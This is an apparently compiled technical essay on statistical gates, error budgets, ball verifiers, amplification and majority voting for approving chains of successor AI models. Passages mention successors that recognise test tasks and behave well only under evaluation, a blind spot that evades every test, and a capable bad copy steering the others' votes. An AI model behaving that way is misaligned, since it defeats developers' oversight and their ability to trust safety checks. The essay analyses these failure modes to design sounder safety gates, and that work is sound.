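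The Statistical Gödel Machine avoids bio-creep by requiring each upgrade to strictly improve a single score. If the developer instead allows a small loss at each step, the theorem still limits wrong decisions, but the losses from many correct decisions can add up to a large decline.

Feng and colleagues also limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. Once a test leaves the window, its allowance becomes available again. Updates can therefore continue, but the total allowance grows without limit over an endless chain. A hospital may accept such a policy because it can replace software that turns out to be worse, but a developer cannot use it for a loss that no later version can undo.

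Without the renewal, the allowance for each test becomes so small that hardly anything passes, a problem statisticians call alpha-death. Wu and colleagues prove a version of this for tests where the evidence from each attempt can favour the candidate by at most a fixed factor C. The expected number of adoptions over the whole chain is then at most C × δ, where δ is the total error budget, provided that the test also keeps to its allowance in a hypothetical case where the candidate makes no difference. With at most ten win-or-loss results per attempt, C is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a 1% budget allows at most about ten adoptions on average, however many good candidates appear. The developer could avoid this limit by gathering more evidence at later attempts. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts do a full review every few years, with automatic approval in between.

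Changing conditions are harder to handle. In a simulation where the better of two versions changed over time, the policy with the error limit ended at about 63% on both measures, while the original software scored 77%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that these methods control the error rate only if the data are independent and come from the same distribution throughout. A chain of successors will probably violate that assumption, since more capable systems take on different work.

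### Agents that edit their own tools

Recent work applies error budgets to agents that rewrite their own instructions, code and tools while the underlying language model stays fixed. Sengupta's system, SEA, builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine and is meant to account for how an edit can change the tasks and results the agent later encounters. SEA's gate subtracts a penalty from a cautious estimate of the improvement, and the penalty grows with the difference between the old and new agents' results.

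Sengupta says that each statistical method in SEA has published support but that nobody has proved the combination safe. The penalty depends on knowing how strongly an edit affects later conditions. The gate's formula also lets through an edit whose corrected estimate is below zero by no more than a set tolerance, so any tolerance above zero could bring back bio-creep. He left this gate out of his live software-engineering tests because it took too long to run, so those results don't show whether it works.

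*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; first titled *Safe Harness Self-Evolution*) examines how an upgrade can fix some tasks and break others. Suppose an agent fails 20% of the time, and fixing some of those failures raises its overall score by at least 5 percentage points. If its success rate on the remaining 80% changes by an average of no more than 4 points, the upgrade loses at most 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points there, so the overall score rises by at least 5 − 3.2 = 1.8 points.

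Cai and colleagues estimate these quantities from tests and subtract a margin for error. If the error probabilities over a run add up to at most δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent's total improvement is at least the sum of the guaranteed gains. Like the theorem of Wu and colleagues, this result doesn't require the steps to be independent, but it also gives a lower bound on the improvement.

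The gate can also stop progress too early. If it always allows for a possible 4-point loss, it rejects every upgrade to an agent that already scores above about 96%, even an upgrade that breaks nothing. A second version of the gate measures each candidate's actual losses and can approve some of these upgrades, though smaller improvements need more testing.

In an experiment on data-science programming problems, the agents proposed 288 modifications. Later tests suggested that between 26% and 39% of them, depending on how the agents had generated them, met a target for improvement. The gate approved only two. For one of the rejected modifications, the later tests gave strong evidence of a real gain. Good modifications were available, but the gate had too little evidence to approve them.

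### Limits of the declared score

The theorem assumes that candidates cannot change the evaluator, the test data, the code that runs the test or the record of spent allowances. Wu and colleagues place all of these in a protected layer that the system may not modify. A proof about the surrounding software could help keep that layer intact. But a candidate that recognises test tasks and behaves better on them would break the guarantee even if the layer stayed intact.

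The developer will sometimes need to change the evaluator, for example when successors take on work that the old tasks don't cover. Wu and colleagues require a separate argument for each such change and count the risk towards the same error budget.

The guarantee also covers only the average of the declared score. Suppose the current version solves 80% of tasks and never causes an irreversible loss, while a candidate solves 82% but causes such a loss on one task in 1,000. Even if the score counts each loss as a failed task, the candidate has the higher average. The gate would correctly approve it as an improvement, and the developer would adopt a dangerous successor without using any of the error budget.

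If the score measures only safety and the current version's score is perfect, no successor can improve on it, so a gate that requires improvement will reject them all. The developer could instead require each successor's chance of causing an irreversible loss to be below a set limit. The chain then has two sources of risk, because the gate may pass a successor that exceeds the limit, and a successor within the limit may still cause a loss.

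Suppose the developer reserves half of the 1% budget for wrong approvals and allows each successor a 0.01% chance of causing an irreversible loss. Fifty correctly approved successors could use up the remaining 0.5%. In an endless chain, the risk limits for successors, like the error allowances, must therefore shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds 0.5%.

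## Gathering enough evidence as the permitted error shrinks

If a developer limits the total permitted error to 1% by allowing 1%/[k(k + 1)] at step k, the allowance is 0.5% at step 1 and about one in a million at step 100. The developer needs far more testing if this allowance limits how often the successor fails than if it limits how often the test misleads the developer.

To show that a successor's chance of an irreversible failure is below p, the developer could run the successor n times in a simulation that would reveal such a failure. If the true chance were p or higher, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials would be at most (1 − p)^n. That probability falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is below an allowance of 0.5% therefore takes about 600 trials without a failure.

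A developer who only wants to show that the successor scores higher on average can use a different test. Wu and colleagues give a sufficient sample size for one based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded results is likely to stray from its true value:

n > (2/μ²) × (√log(1/α) + √log(1/β))².

Here μ is the true gain on a score from 0 to 1, α is the allowed chance of adopting a successor that is no better, and β is the chance of missing a real gain. The last column of the table uses μ = 0.05 and β = 10%.

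| Step | Allowance | Clean trials to show a failure rate below it | Samples to show a gain of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 600 | 11,700 |
| 10 | 0.0091% | 33,000 | 16,700 |
| 100 | 0.000099% | 3 million | 21,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000010% | 300 million | 27,000 |

The number of clean trials needed grows in proportion to 1/p, while the number of samples needed to compare average scores grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Over the first 100 steps, the developer would need about 103 million clean trials but only about 2 million samples. Someone who confused the two requirements might run 21,900 trials at step 100, see no failures, and conclude that the failure rate was below one in a million, when those trials would support only a rate below about 1 in 7,300.

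Even 3/p trials are too few for a long chain, because each test at 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of passing a successor that exceeds the limit. Suppose the developer again splits the budget equally between wrong approvals and failures of correctly approved successors, and spreads each half across the steps according to the schedule. Each test then needs log(1/α)/p clean trials, where α is the permitted chance of a wrong approval at that step. This comes to about 2,400 trials at step 1, 220,000 at step 10 and 29 million at step 100.

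A trial also has to represent everything the successor does before the next one replaces it. If a successor will carry out 1,000 tasks and each trial covers only one, the failure rate per task must be 1,000 times lower, and the developer needs 1,000 times as many trials.

Another reason comparing average scores can require many samples is that, as Cai and colleagues point out, gains get smaller as an agent approaches a perfect score. Halving the gain quadruples the sample size. An agent that already solves 99% of its tasks can gain at most 0.01, and detecting that gain would take about 290,000 samples at step 1. A better test may need fewer, since the formula gives a sufficient number of samples, which isn't necessarily the minimum.

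### Finding rare failures with fewer trials

Researchers have found ways to estimate rare failure rates without waiting for failures to turn up at random. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that random sampling needs about 10 million runs to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth of that rate. They tested three small language models on school maths problems generated from templates and found that the failures clustered. On one template, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b-low's failures came from questions containing the fraction 2/7.

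Their method samples more heavily from the kinds of question that have already caused failures, then reweights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same principle, importance sampling, to harmful answers and reports reliable estimates from a tenth of the samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead shift computing power towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in the failure being studied.

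Reducing the number of trials by a factor of 156 would cut the 3 million needed at step 100 to about 19,000, roughly the number needed at step 8 without the reduction. At step 1,000 the developer would still need 1.9 million. Because the number of trials grows with the square of the step number, reducing it by a constant factor only delays the problem.

These methods also work best on failures that someone can already produce. The sampling method of Kim and colleagues doesn't adapt until it finds a first failure, and they left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to study. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how the estimate can also be badly wrong when the altered sampling rarely produces a kind of failure that the original model does produce, because the few examples it finds carry enormous weights. A developer could then report a low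 failure rate after missing the most important kind of failure.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, put an upper limit on the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Their method extends a 1953 technique for estimating the chance that the next animal a biologist sees belongs to a species not seen before. The limit is valid no matter when the developer decides to stop testing, and on records of real coding agents it was tighter than the limits from simpler versions of the 1953 technique.

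This helps a developer who can repair each kind of failure once it appears. It doesn't avoid the rule of three, because a kind of failure with probability p can stay hidden for about 3/p outputs. Li and colleagues also assume that the test inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution as real use, or from one that differs from it in a known way. That assumption is unlikely to hold throughout a successor chain.

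### A limit on gates with fixed evidence

If the developer collects the same amount of evidence at every step, shrinking allowances make good upgrades harder to approve. Wu and colleagues calculated the effect for a candidate with a true average gain of 0.10, tested on at most 512 results that each counted as +1 or −1. With a 5% lifetime budget, their betting test would approve the candidate 23.6% of the time at the first attempt, 4.6% at the tenth and 1.0% at the fortieth. No test limited to 512 results could approve it more than 62%, 14.6% and 4.0% of the time at those attempts.

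In a single-author preprint, Scrivens states this difficulty as a theorem about endless chains. He requires that a gate's false acceptance rates δ_n have a finite sum and that the shares t_n of safe proposals it accepts have an infinite sum. The second condition rules out a gate that protects the developer by eventually rejecting everything.

The gate sees some reading of each proposal, such as a test score. Let w be how many times likelier a given reading is for a safe proposal than for an unsafe one. Averaging over unsafe proposals, which E denotes here, gives

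t_n = E[w × A_n],

where A_n is 1 for readings the gate accepts and 0 for the rest. Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product. For any a greater than 1, it gives

t_n ≤ (E[w^a])^(1/a) × δ_n^(1 − 1/a), or t_n ≤ C × δ_n^β,

with β = 1 − 1/a. The constant C depends on how well the readings separate safe proposals from unsafe ones, and not on where the developer sets the threshold.

Suppose that δ_n is at most c/n^p for some p greater than 1. Then t_n is at most a constant divided by n^(pβ). If a is greater than p/(p − 1), then pβ is greater than 1, so the t_n have a finite sum. By the first Borel–Cantelli lemma, the gate will then, with probability 1, accept only finitely many safe proposals. For example, when p = 2, taking a = 3 makes t_n fall at least as fast as 1/n^(4/3).

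The theorem assumes that E[w^a] is finite for some a above p/(p − 1). It also assumes that the readings overlap, so that no set of readings sometimes comes from safe proposals but never from unsafe ones.

The proof doesn't cover every schedule with a finite sum. If δ_n falls as 1/(n log² n), the sum of δ_n^β is infinite for every β below 1, so the bound no longer implies that the gate must stop. Scrivens acknowledges that the best possible gate could then meet both conditions, but says power-law schedules cover all the practically relevant cases. Sengupta's schedule for self-modifying agents is one of these exceptions, so they do have a practical use.

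Scrivens also gives a ceiling for finite chains that applies to every schedule. In his example, the readings follow bell-shaped normal distributions, and the averages for safe and unsafe proposals are one standard deviation apart. The best gate accepts the readings that most favour safety, and dividing the false acceptance budget B equally among N steps gives the most useful acceptances:

N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + 1),

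where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. With B = 1, the ceilings are:

| Steps | Most safe proposals the gate can be expected to accept |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 18.3 |
| 10,000 | 32.7 |
| 100,000 | 54.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 87.2 |

These figures assume that every proposal is safe, so in a million steps the gate would reject more than 999,900 good proposals.

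### What the ceiling depends on

The figure of 87 comes from a budget of B = 1, which is far too large for a developer who will accept only 1% total risk. With B = 0.01, the ceiling falls to about two safe proposals in a million steps.

That smaller budget covers the case where every proposal is unsafe. If only one in twenty is unsafe, false-acceptance rates that sum to 0.2 keep the total risk within 1%, and the ceiling rises from two to about 22. If unsafe proposals became rarer fast enough for their probabilities to have a finite sum, the gate could keep the same threshold forever and keep accepting a constant share of the safe ones. The developer would then need evidence that unsafe proposals were becoming rarer, which brings back the difficulty of showing that a rare event is rare.

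The most important assumption is that the gate gets only one reading of each proposal. With one reading and a false acceptance rate of one in a million, it can accept at most 87 in a million safe proposals. Suppose it can instead take m readings with independent errors. Averaging them leaves the two means unchanged and divides the standard deviation by √m, so the separation between the means grows from 1 to √m standard deviations. To accept half of the safe proposals at the same false acceptance rate, the gate needs √m = 4.75, or about 23 readings.

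The next table applies this to the developer's 1% schedule.

| Step | False acceptance allowed | Safe proposals accepted with one look | Looks needed to accept about half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5.8% | 7 |
| 10 | 0.0091% | 0.30% | 14 |
| 100 | 0.000099% | 0.0087% | 23 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000010% | 0.0002% | 32 |

With one look per proposal, the gate accepts an average of only about 0.2 safe proposals over the endless chain, so it would probably never accept any. If the number of looks grows as in the last column, the gate accepts about half of the safe proposals at every step, and its false acceptance rates still add up to 1%. The theorem remains correct, but it concerns gates whose evidence per step doesn't grow. Scrivens's extension to changing conditions makes the same assumption, since it requires a fixed limit on how different the readings from safe and unsafe proposals can be.

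Wu and colleagues' proven limit on the number of adoptions also depends on fixed evidence, and they note that a lifetime error limit alone doesn't force progress to stop. If w never exceeds their fixed factor C, then t_n ≤ C × δ_n, so even Sengupta's schedule leads to finitely many acceptances. That schedule escapes Scrivens's theorem only because w has no upper limit with normal distributions, where a very high reading can favour safety by any factor.

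Neither result predicts when a real chain would stall. For a test with 512 win-or-loss outcomes, Wu and colleagues' limit on the expected number of adoptions is 2⁵¹² times the error budget, which is too large to be useful in practice.

### When looks are independent

Scrivens argues that the theorem still applies to a group of different gates that accepts only what every member approves, because the group is itself a single gate. This is right if all the members examine the same reading. If each member makes a new measurement, the group has more evidence, and the constant C in the bound changes.

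Asking the same model repeatedly may add very little evidence. Kim and colleagues had each model answer a question several times and took the majority answer. This removed random errors, but the remaining failures became more concentrated on particular inputs. Repeated verdicts from one reviewer would probably share the same mistakes.

Even a weak correlation between looks can make the target unreachable. If the errors of every pair of looks have a correlation of 0.05, then m looks are worth

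m / (1 + 0.05(m − 1))

independent ones. This never reaches 20, so no number of looks could replace the 23 independent ones needed at step 100. With a correlation of 0.01, 29 looks would be enough.

A blind spot shared by all the tests is worse. Suppose one unsafe successor in 1,000 recognises every test and behaves well throughout. The false acceptance rate then can't fall below 0.1%, however many tests the developer adds. If one proposal in twenty is unsafe, the blind spot adds 0.005% to the risk of each step, which uses up the 1% budget in 200 steps.

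Fresh test questions give independent evidence only about the source they come from. In Wu and colleagues' image experiment, the first attempt made 25,000 random draws from a pool of photographs, which included 19,661 different photographs. Repeats were acceptable because each draw was a new random choice from the same pool, and the test measured accuracy on that pool. More draws would have measured that accuracy more precisely but given no information about photographs from elsewhere. Similarly, a developer who keeps sampling from a fixed collection of safety tests learns only how the successor behaves on that collection.

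For a successor chain, the most useful additional checks would therefore use different methods as well as different questions, perhaps combining behavioural tests, measurements of internal activity and reviews by an unrelated model. The developer could plant known flaws in some models and count how often different methods miss the same one. But to support a false acceptance rate of one in a million directly, the developer would need to test about 3 million flawed models and have the gate reject all of them.

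### Accepting only changes inside a proven region

Scrivens proposes avoiding false acceptances altogether. His gate, the ball verifier, starts from a model already known to be safe and accepts a change only if the new parameters (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) are close enough to the old ones. Suppose the safe model is a margin m away from violating the safety condition, and that changing the parameters by a distance d can move it towards a violation by at most L × d. Any change smaller than

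r = m/L

then leaves the model safe. The accepted region is a ball of radius r around the known parameters, and L is called a Lipschitz constant.

The theorem does not apply to this gate because the gate accepts a region that contains safe proposals and no unsafe ones, which the overlap assumption rules out. The advantage comes from knowing such a region, so a classifier that accepted exactly the same region would do equally well. As with any proof, the guarantee also depends on how the developer defines safety.

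Scrivens tested the verifier on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, by training 147,456 additional ones. He counted a model as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, stayed below twice the fine-tuned model's value of 16.3, which left a margin of about 16.3. All 50 random changes he tested inside the ball were safe by this definition, and he reports that the gate would accept 35.2% of safe changes.

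By the rule of three, 50 safe changes show only that fewer than about 6% of changes inside the ball are unsafe. The claim of zero false acceptances therefore depends on L, which Scrivens estimated by changing the parameters in 100 random directions and multiplying the result by five for caution. This gave L = 0.168. Dividing the margin of 16.3 by L gives a radius of about 97, but he capped the radius at 2.53, the largest distance at which he had measured L. Outside the ball, 8 of 100 changes were unsafe. If any of those lay within a distance of 97, the estimate of L was too low to support a guarantee without the cap.

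Perplexity is also a poor stand-in for the danger in a successor chain, since a model with harmful goals could predict text perfectly well.

Scrivens (2026) reports further experiments in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*. Most used simulated robots controlled by small neural networks, and in the first of them a change was unsafe if it made the robot enter an obstacle. He tried 18 classifier gates, and all failed his two conditions. One accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones over 500 steps. Another, which he retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. A deep network that classified every training example correctly still accepted many unsafe changes among new proposals.

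These failures show that the readings contained very little information. Across three simulated robots, the average readings for safe and unsafe changes were only 0.059 to 0.091 standard deviations apart. At that separation, a gate that accepts 1% of unsafe changes can accept only about 1.2% or 1.3% of safe ones. Meeting the target of accepting one in a million unsafe changes, while still accepting half of the safe ones, would take roughly 2,700 to 6,500 independent readings of each change. But runs of 200 or 500 steps cannot show whether an infinite sum converges, and most of the gates failed because their thresholds stayed fixed, whereas the theorem concerns thresholds that tighten.

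For controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens calculated limits on L instead of estimating them, and every change he tested inside the ball was safe. To let a system move further, he used ball chaining, in which the system improves within one ball, the developer checks the improved version in full, and that version becomes the centre of the next ball. In a test with a robot arm and obstacles, four of five runs had no false acceptances over ten balls, but the fifth had 6 in 400 checks. In a representative run, the safety margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 as the arm's performance improved.

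Each new ball needs a new safety check and a new value of L, and either could be wrong. Chaining therefore brings back a step risk for every ball, and those risks must again have a finite sum.

The largest experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (7.6 billion parameters) for 200 steps. The gate accepted 158 steps (79%) because they stayed inside the current ball. The other 42 triggered a full check with ten prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and the model passed every time. When Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 checks and finished with a score of 0.98, which he lists as not safe. He takes this as evidence that the ball works with any safety check. For a developer, it matters more that the ten-prompt check found no problem in a run of the same kind.

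The verifier also permits only small changes. Scrivens calculates that one ball has room for about 3.5 training steps for models the size of GPT-2, and about 2.3 for a 7-billion-parameter design. A successor with a different architecture has no position in the old model's parameter space, so the distance between them is undefined. The developer would need another way to establish that successor's safety before drawing the first ball around it.

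## Using amplification without letting errors grow

A developer who trusts the current model but cannot check its successor's work could have many copies of the current model do the checking together. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) presents a training method based on this idea, called iterated amplification. Copies of a weak agent answer hard questions together, a new model learns to give the same answers alone, and the cycle repeats with copies of the new model. Each cycle is one step in a successor chain, so the developer needs to know whether errors grow or shrink from one cycle to the next.

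### One cycle of amplification

Suppose a person has to compare two designs for a city's transit system. The person asks one copy of the agent what each design would cost, another which passengers each would serve badly, and a third what could go wrong, and then combines the answers. The person and the copies together form the amplified system. In the distillation step, the developer trains the agent to predict the amplified system's final answers without splitting the question.

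At first the agent answers at random, so the person can only answer easy questions. Once the agent has learned those answers, the person can use it to answer slightly harder questions, and the agent learns those answers too. If every question splits into ten and each cycle adds a level, then after six cycles the agent stands in for a tree with a million people at the bottom. To save human effort, a second model learns to imitate the person's part. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the amplified system also inspects the agent whenever training changes it.

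Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the agent had to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 repeats of the same shuffle of 64 items. A hand-written program took the person's role and split the question, for example by replacing 20 shuffles with two rounds of ten. The agents learned almost as quickly as agents trained on the correct answers. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

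In the same experiments, accuracy fell slightly with depth. The trained agent was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. At each new depth, the amplified system was slightly less accurate than the agent had been one level down, because it needed several answers from the agent to all be correct.

### What the method assumes

Amplification can only work for a successor chain if several things are true:

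- **People can split the questions.** The experiments don't test this, because a program did the splitting.
- **Copies can answer the parts without the whole context.** If a copy reads one page of a hundred-page design, it may miss a flaw that appears only when someone compares two distant pages.
- **Several copies do better than one.** The gain can be small, and the copies can work one after another, so this is easier than organising a human team.
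- **Distillation is faithful.** The new model has to give the amplified system's answers, including to every kind of subquestion that later cycles will ask. It may reach them by a completely different method, so a record of how the copies split the question doesn't show how the new model works.

In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky objected that he could see no concrete set-up that met all the requirements at once, and that Christiano's answers to one difficulty seemed to make others worse. The conflict between capability and reliability is a good test of this objection because Christiano has stated what it would take to resolve it.

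### Ten decisions and three voters

Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of making a decision bad enough to ruin the whole answer. If the answer depends on ten such decisions, it has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, chance of being ruined. A model that imitates those answers faithfully has the same error rate, so after a second cycle of amplification, an answer built from ten of its decisions is ruined 63% of the time.

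In 2016 Christiano proposed a second procedure, reliability amplification, to undo this damage. Three copies discuss a problem and each proposes an action. Each then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If each copy has a small chance e of behaving badly, the chance that two or more of the three do so is about 3e², which is much smaller than e.

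The chance that exactly one copy is bad is much larger, about 3e. If the system then chose a proposal at random, it would pick the bad one a third of the time, and the error would be e again. The procedure helps only if the two good copies can recognise each other's proposals better than chance. If they let the bad proposal through with probability b, the new error is about 3be + 3e². To cancel the tenfold increase from combining ten decisions, b must be below 1/30.

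Reliability amplification also costs capability, because the copies spend time criticising each other that they could have spent on the problem. Suppose it divides the error by R and lowers capability by Δ, while capability amplification multiplies the error by R′ and raises capability by Δ′. Christiano's condition for gaining both is

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

For example, suppose a capability step adds five points of capability and multiplies the error by ten, while a reliability step removes two points and divides the error by four. Three capability steps add 15 points and multiply the error by 1,000. Adding five reliability steps removes ten points and divides the error by 1,024, which leaves the agent five points more capable and slightly more reliable than at the start. If each reliability step removed four points instead, the agent would end up five points less capable. Christiano thought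 it quite plausible, but not certain, that a suitable procedure exists.

He also explained when voting would fail:

- **The good copies may not agree.** Ordinary computers vote on calculations with one right answer. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies with different good answers cannot recognise each other's as good, voting can never reduce the error below 1%.
- **The bad copy may be much more capable.** It could then propose an action whose danger the others can't see, or steer them towards the worse of their own two proposals.
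- **A plan may depend on one copy.** Three good copies may each start a different good plan. Once the group takes the first step of one plan, it may depend on the copy that understands the rest. The copies therefore need to write down a shared plan that any of them could continue.

### A threshold of one third of a percent

A simple model shows how the error changes over many cycles. Suppose every cycle combines ten decisions into an answer, produces three such answers independently, and takes the majority. Assume also that two good copies always outvote a bad one. Each answer is bad with probability of about 10e, and at least two of the three are bad with probability of about 3(10e)², so the new error is

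e′ = 300e².

The error shrinks only if 300e is less than 1, which means e must be below one third of a percent. An error that starts at 1% grows to about 3% and then 27%. One that starts at 0.1% shrinks to 0.03% and then 0.003%.

A chain that starts below the threshold can still use up a developer's 1% risk budget. Suppose each new model makes one decision that would be irreversible if it went wrong, so that the step risk equals the model's error rate. A chain that starts with an error rate of 0.1% then has a total risk of about 0.13%, however long it runs. A chain that starts at 0.3% also improves at every cycle, but so slowly at first that its total risk is about 1%.

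The developer can raise the threshold by voting earlier. If three copies vote on each of the ten decisions before anyone combines them, the new error is 10 × 3e² = 30e², and the threshold rises to about 3.3%. A model with a 1% error would then improve. However, the copies have to agree on every intermediate decision, which is harder if they follow different plans.

### Distillation errors and shared errors

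The vote takes place before distillation, so it cannot correct mistakes that distillation adds. If distillation adds 0.01% to the error in every cycle, the new error is 300e² + 0.01%. A chain that starts at 0.1% improves for a few cycles and then stays at about 0.0103%. At that constant risk per step, the developer's budget lasts about 85 cycles, and an unlimited chain is certain to fail. If distillation adds more than about 0.083% per cycle, the error grows from any starting point. An unlimited chain therefore needs distillation errors with a finite sum, which probably requires more training and testing at each cycle.

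Voting also cannot correct an error that all the voters make. Let s be the share of errors common to all three copies, which may be large because related models tend to fail together. Combining ten decisions multiplies the shared errors by ten and the vote leaves them alone, so

e′ = 10se + 300(1 − s)²e².

The error falls only if s is below one tenth, however small e is. Neither voting on each decision separately nor adding more voters changes this limit. The table uses these formulas and starts every chain at 0.1%.

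| Cycle | Independent errors | Distillation adds 0.01% | 5% of errors shared | 20% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.077% | 0.22% |
| 2 | 0.0027% | 0.015% | 0.055% | 0.53% |
| 3 | 0.00002% | 0.011% | 0.035% | 1.6% |
| Total risk of an endless chain | 0.13% | 100% | 0.31% | 100% |

With 5% shared, the error eventually halves at each cycle, and the total stays within the budget. The developer would need to know that the share was 5% and not 20%. But at an error rate of 0.1%, a test of 10,000 decisions would produce only about ten errors per copy, too few to reliably tell the two cases apart.

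*DIANOIA* (2026) gives a similar limit for agents that review each other's work. If the reviewers' errors have a correlation ρ, the final error is at least ρ times the initial error, however many reviewers there are. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026), nine workers vote, and occasionally all of them become less accurate at once. Suppose each worker normally errs 5% of the time, but in 1% of cases each errs 80% of the time. The majority is wrong in about 0.003% of normal cases and 98% of the others, so the overall error is about 1%, almost all of it from that 1% of cases.

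In a delegation tree, the error rate also depends on how branches report their votes. If three branches of three workers each report only their majority, the error rate in normal cases rises from 0.003% to 0.016%, because a two-to-one vote then counts as much as a unanimous one. Branches can avoid this increase by reporting the number of votes on each side.

### Von Neumann's unreliable components

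The mathematician John von Neumann studied a similar problem in 1952, when computers ran on unreliable valves. Pippenger (1988), in *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise*, describes his solution, which alternates layers of components that compute with layers that correct errors. Each correcting component, or gate, takes the majority of three inputs, but the gate can also fail and give the opposite output. If each input is wrong with probability ξ and the gate fails with probability ε, all independently, the output is wrong with probability

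f(ξ) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3ξ² − 2ξ³).

Repeated correction works only if ε is below 1/6. When the inputs are right only slightly more often than wrong, a perfect majority vote makes that lead about 1.5 times larger, while gate failures multiply it by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 1/6 the two effects cancel, since 1.5 × 2/3 = 1, and any lead gradually disappears.

The limit of 1/6 is much higher than the one third of a percent in the amplification model because it covers only correction, while the amplification model makes ten decisions between votes. In Pippenger's analysis, a layer of computing gates can roughly triple the error, so if gates fail once in a million times, there can be only about six computing layers between corrections. The limit also depends on the type of gate. For a design made of NAND gates, a common logic component, PRISM's *NAND Multiplexing* gives von Neumann's limit as 1.07% and a later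 one as 8.856%.

Even below the limit, the output error never reaches zero, because the last voting gate can fail. With ε = 1%, the output error cannot fall below about 1.03%. This remaining error resembles the distillation error and would have the same result in an endless chain of irreversible decisions. Von Neumann's method also requires failures to be independent, which is easier to justify for separate valves than for copies of one model.

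### Inputs that defeat every copy

Voting removes random errors, but not failures that a particular input causes in every copy. On a question where each copy is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 65% of the time, so voting makes the result worse.

Christiano proposed security amplification for failures that depend on the input. He suggested judging a system by how hard it is to find an input that makes it fail, rather than by how common such inputs are, because an attacker will search for them and even a very rare one can be dangerous. If each cycle made the search several times harder, attacks would eventually become impractical.

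His candidate method, meta-execution, prevents any copy from seeing the whole input. Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. The system gives each word to a different copy, and other copies ask those copies what the words mean and how they fit together. Together they can work out what a sentence means without any copy reading all of it. To trigger the failure, an attacker has to get the system to produce the phrase in its own reasoning. The copies can make this harder by varying their wording at random.

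The same approach might protect the agent from persuasive but wrong arguments. One copy could check whether a conclusion follows from two premises without seeing what the argument is about. This doesn't help if the argument still looks convincing at every level of abstraction. In that case, no number of cycles can make the system more secure than the difficulty of finding such an argument allows. Christiano was unsure whether to call such an argument a flaw, since the agent would approve of every step that led it to agree.

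He later added that meta-execution clearly could not work on its own, although he still found the general approach plausible. Even if it worked, it would remove only weaknesses that came from the original human judgements. Distillation could add new weaknesses at every cycle, and a developer could not directly count the ones they had not found.

### Voting on tasks with up to a million steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether splitting and voting can prevent errors over long tasks. It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks one at a time between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and a system using a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, made all of them without an error. The model chose each move in a separate call that contained the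 strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system sampled answers for each move until one led every other by three votes, and it discarded answers that were too long or wrongly formatted.

If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree on the same alternative, the right move wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Suppose one vote in 1,000 is wrong. Without voting, a million correct moves in a row would be practically impossible. With a required lead of two votes, the chance of at least one error in the whole task is about 65%, and with a lead of three it is 0.1%. The developer could continue forever within a 1% risk budget by raising the lead from three votes to four after the first million steps, to five after the first hundred million, and so on. The total risk would be about 0.11% if the votes remained independent.

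Meyerson and colleagues checked this assumption before the full run. In two independent runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model got no move wrong both times. In the full task, however, when the system accepted long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Discarding those answers removed some of the shared errors. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason.

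Voting did much worse on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which a player swaps two rows of n pieces in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave the model o4-mini the strategy, had it make one move per call, and again required a lead of three votes. The model solved 76% of puzzles with 143 moves, 16% with 168 moves and none with 195. Most moves were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, often because it lost count of a long row of identical pieces. If each vote is wrong 60% of the time, the right move wins only 23% of the time when the required lead is three, and 1.7% of the time when it is ten.

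This is a direct problem for systems such as *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), whose main reliability calculation assumes that repeated calls with different random seeds err independently. Changing the seed can change the model's answer, but not which answer is most likely. Unanimous agreement was also unreliable. On some of the longest puzzles, Pushkin and Abbé increased the number of votes per move to 70 because the base votes so often agreed on a wrong move.

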